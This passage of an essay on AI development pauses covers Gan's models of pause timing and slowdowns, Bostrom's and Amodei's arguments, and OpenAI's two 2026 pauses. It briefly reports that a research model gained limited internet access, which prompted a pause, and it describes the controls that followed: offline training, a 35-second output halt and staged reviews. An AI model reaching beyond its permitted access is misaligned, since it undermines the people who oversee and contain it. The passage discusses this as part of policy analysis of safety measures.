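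Nora Belrose expected a pause to end in a hurry as rivals caught up. In Gan's second model, the pressure on an agreement grows with compute even while both sides obey it, which supports part of this view. But cheaper monitoring, shared safety research or a shorter pause could help in the model, so it does not imply that every pause will end badly.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts overhang among the risks of a pause, but also gives a reason to pause later. Stronger AI systems may make safety research more productive, so a month of work near the end could be worth several at the beginning. Gan tested this with a year-long pause for safety research. If research became three times as productive by the end of the period, an immediate pause was still best. If half of the early knowledge also became useless, the best start moved to month 9.2. Even then, waiting lowered the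 risk by only 3 points more than starting at once. A lab that waited a few months too long would face more risk than if it had paused immediately.

In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues for slowing gains in AI capability. According to Gan's summary, this could give researchers another year or two to test AI systems, understand how they work and make them pursue the intended goals. Amodei also argues that today's models have made such research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

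A slowdown depends more on the productivity of safety research than an early pause does. It lengthens the time spent at every level, including the most dangerous ones, so it loses the advantage of passing through those quickly. Gan examined a rule that cuts the share of compute used for development from 50% to 7.7% and raises the share for safety research from 5% to 25%. At the fitted productivity, this rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 59 percentage points. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability by 5 points, while the early pause still lowers it by almost 5. The strength of Amodei's case therefore depends on whether he is right about research.

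### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its work twice in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models. This pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

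The company replaced its second pause with new safety rules, as happened with the biology pauses. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

OpenAI's models produced another important result seventeen days after the second pause ended. On 18 October, they found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves posed in 1991, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). This is not evidence of catch-up growth, because the models may have finished most of their training before the pause. The pause also lasted only eleven days, so it could hardly have built up a backlog. Even if OpenAI's compute was growing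 fourfold a year, it would have grown only about 4% in that time.
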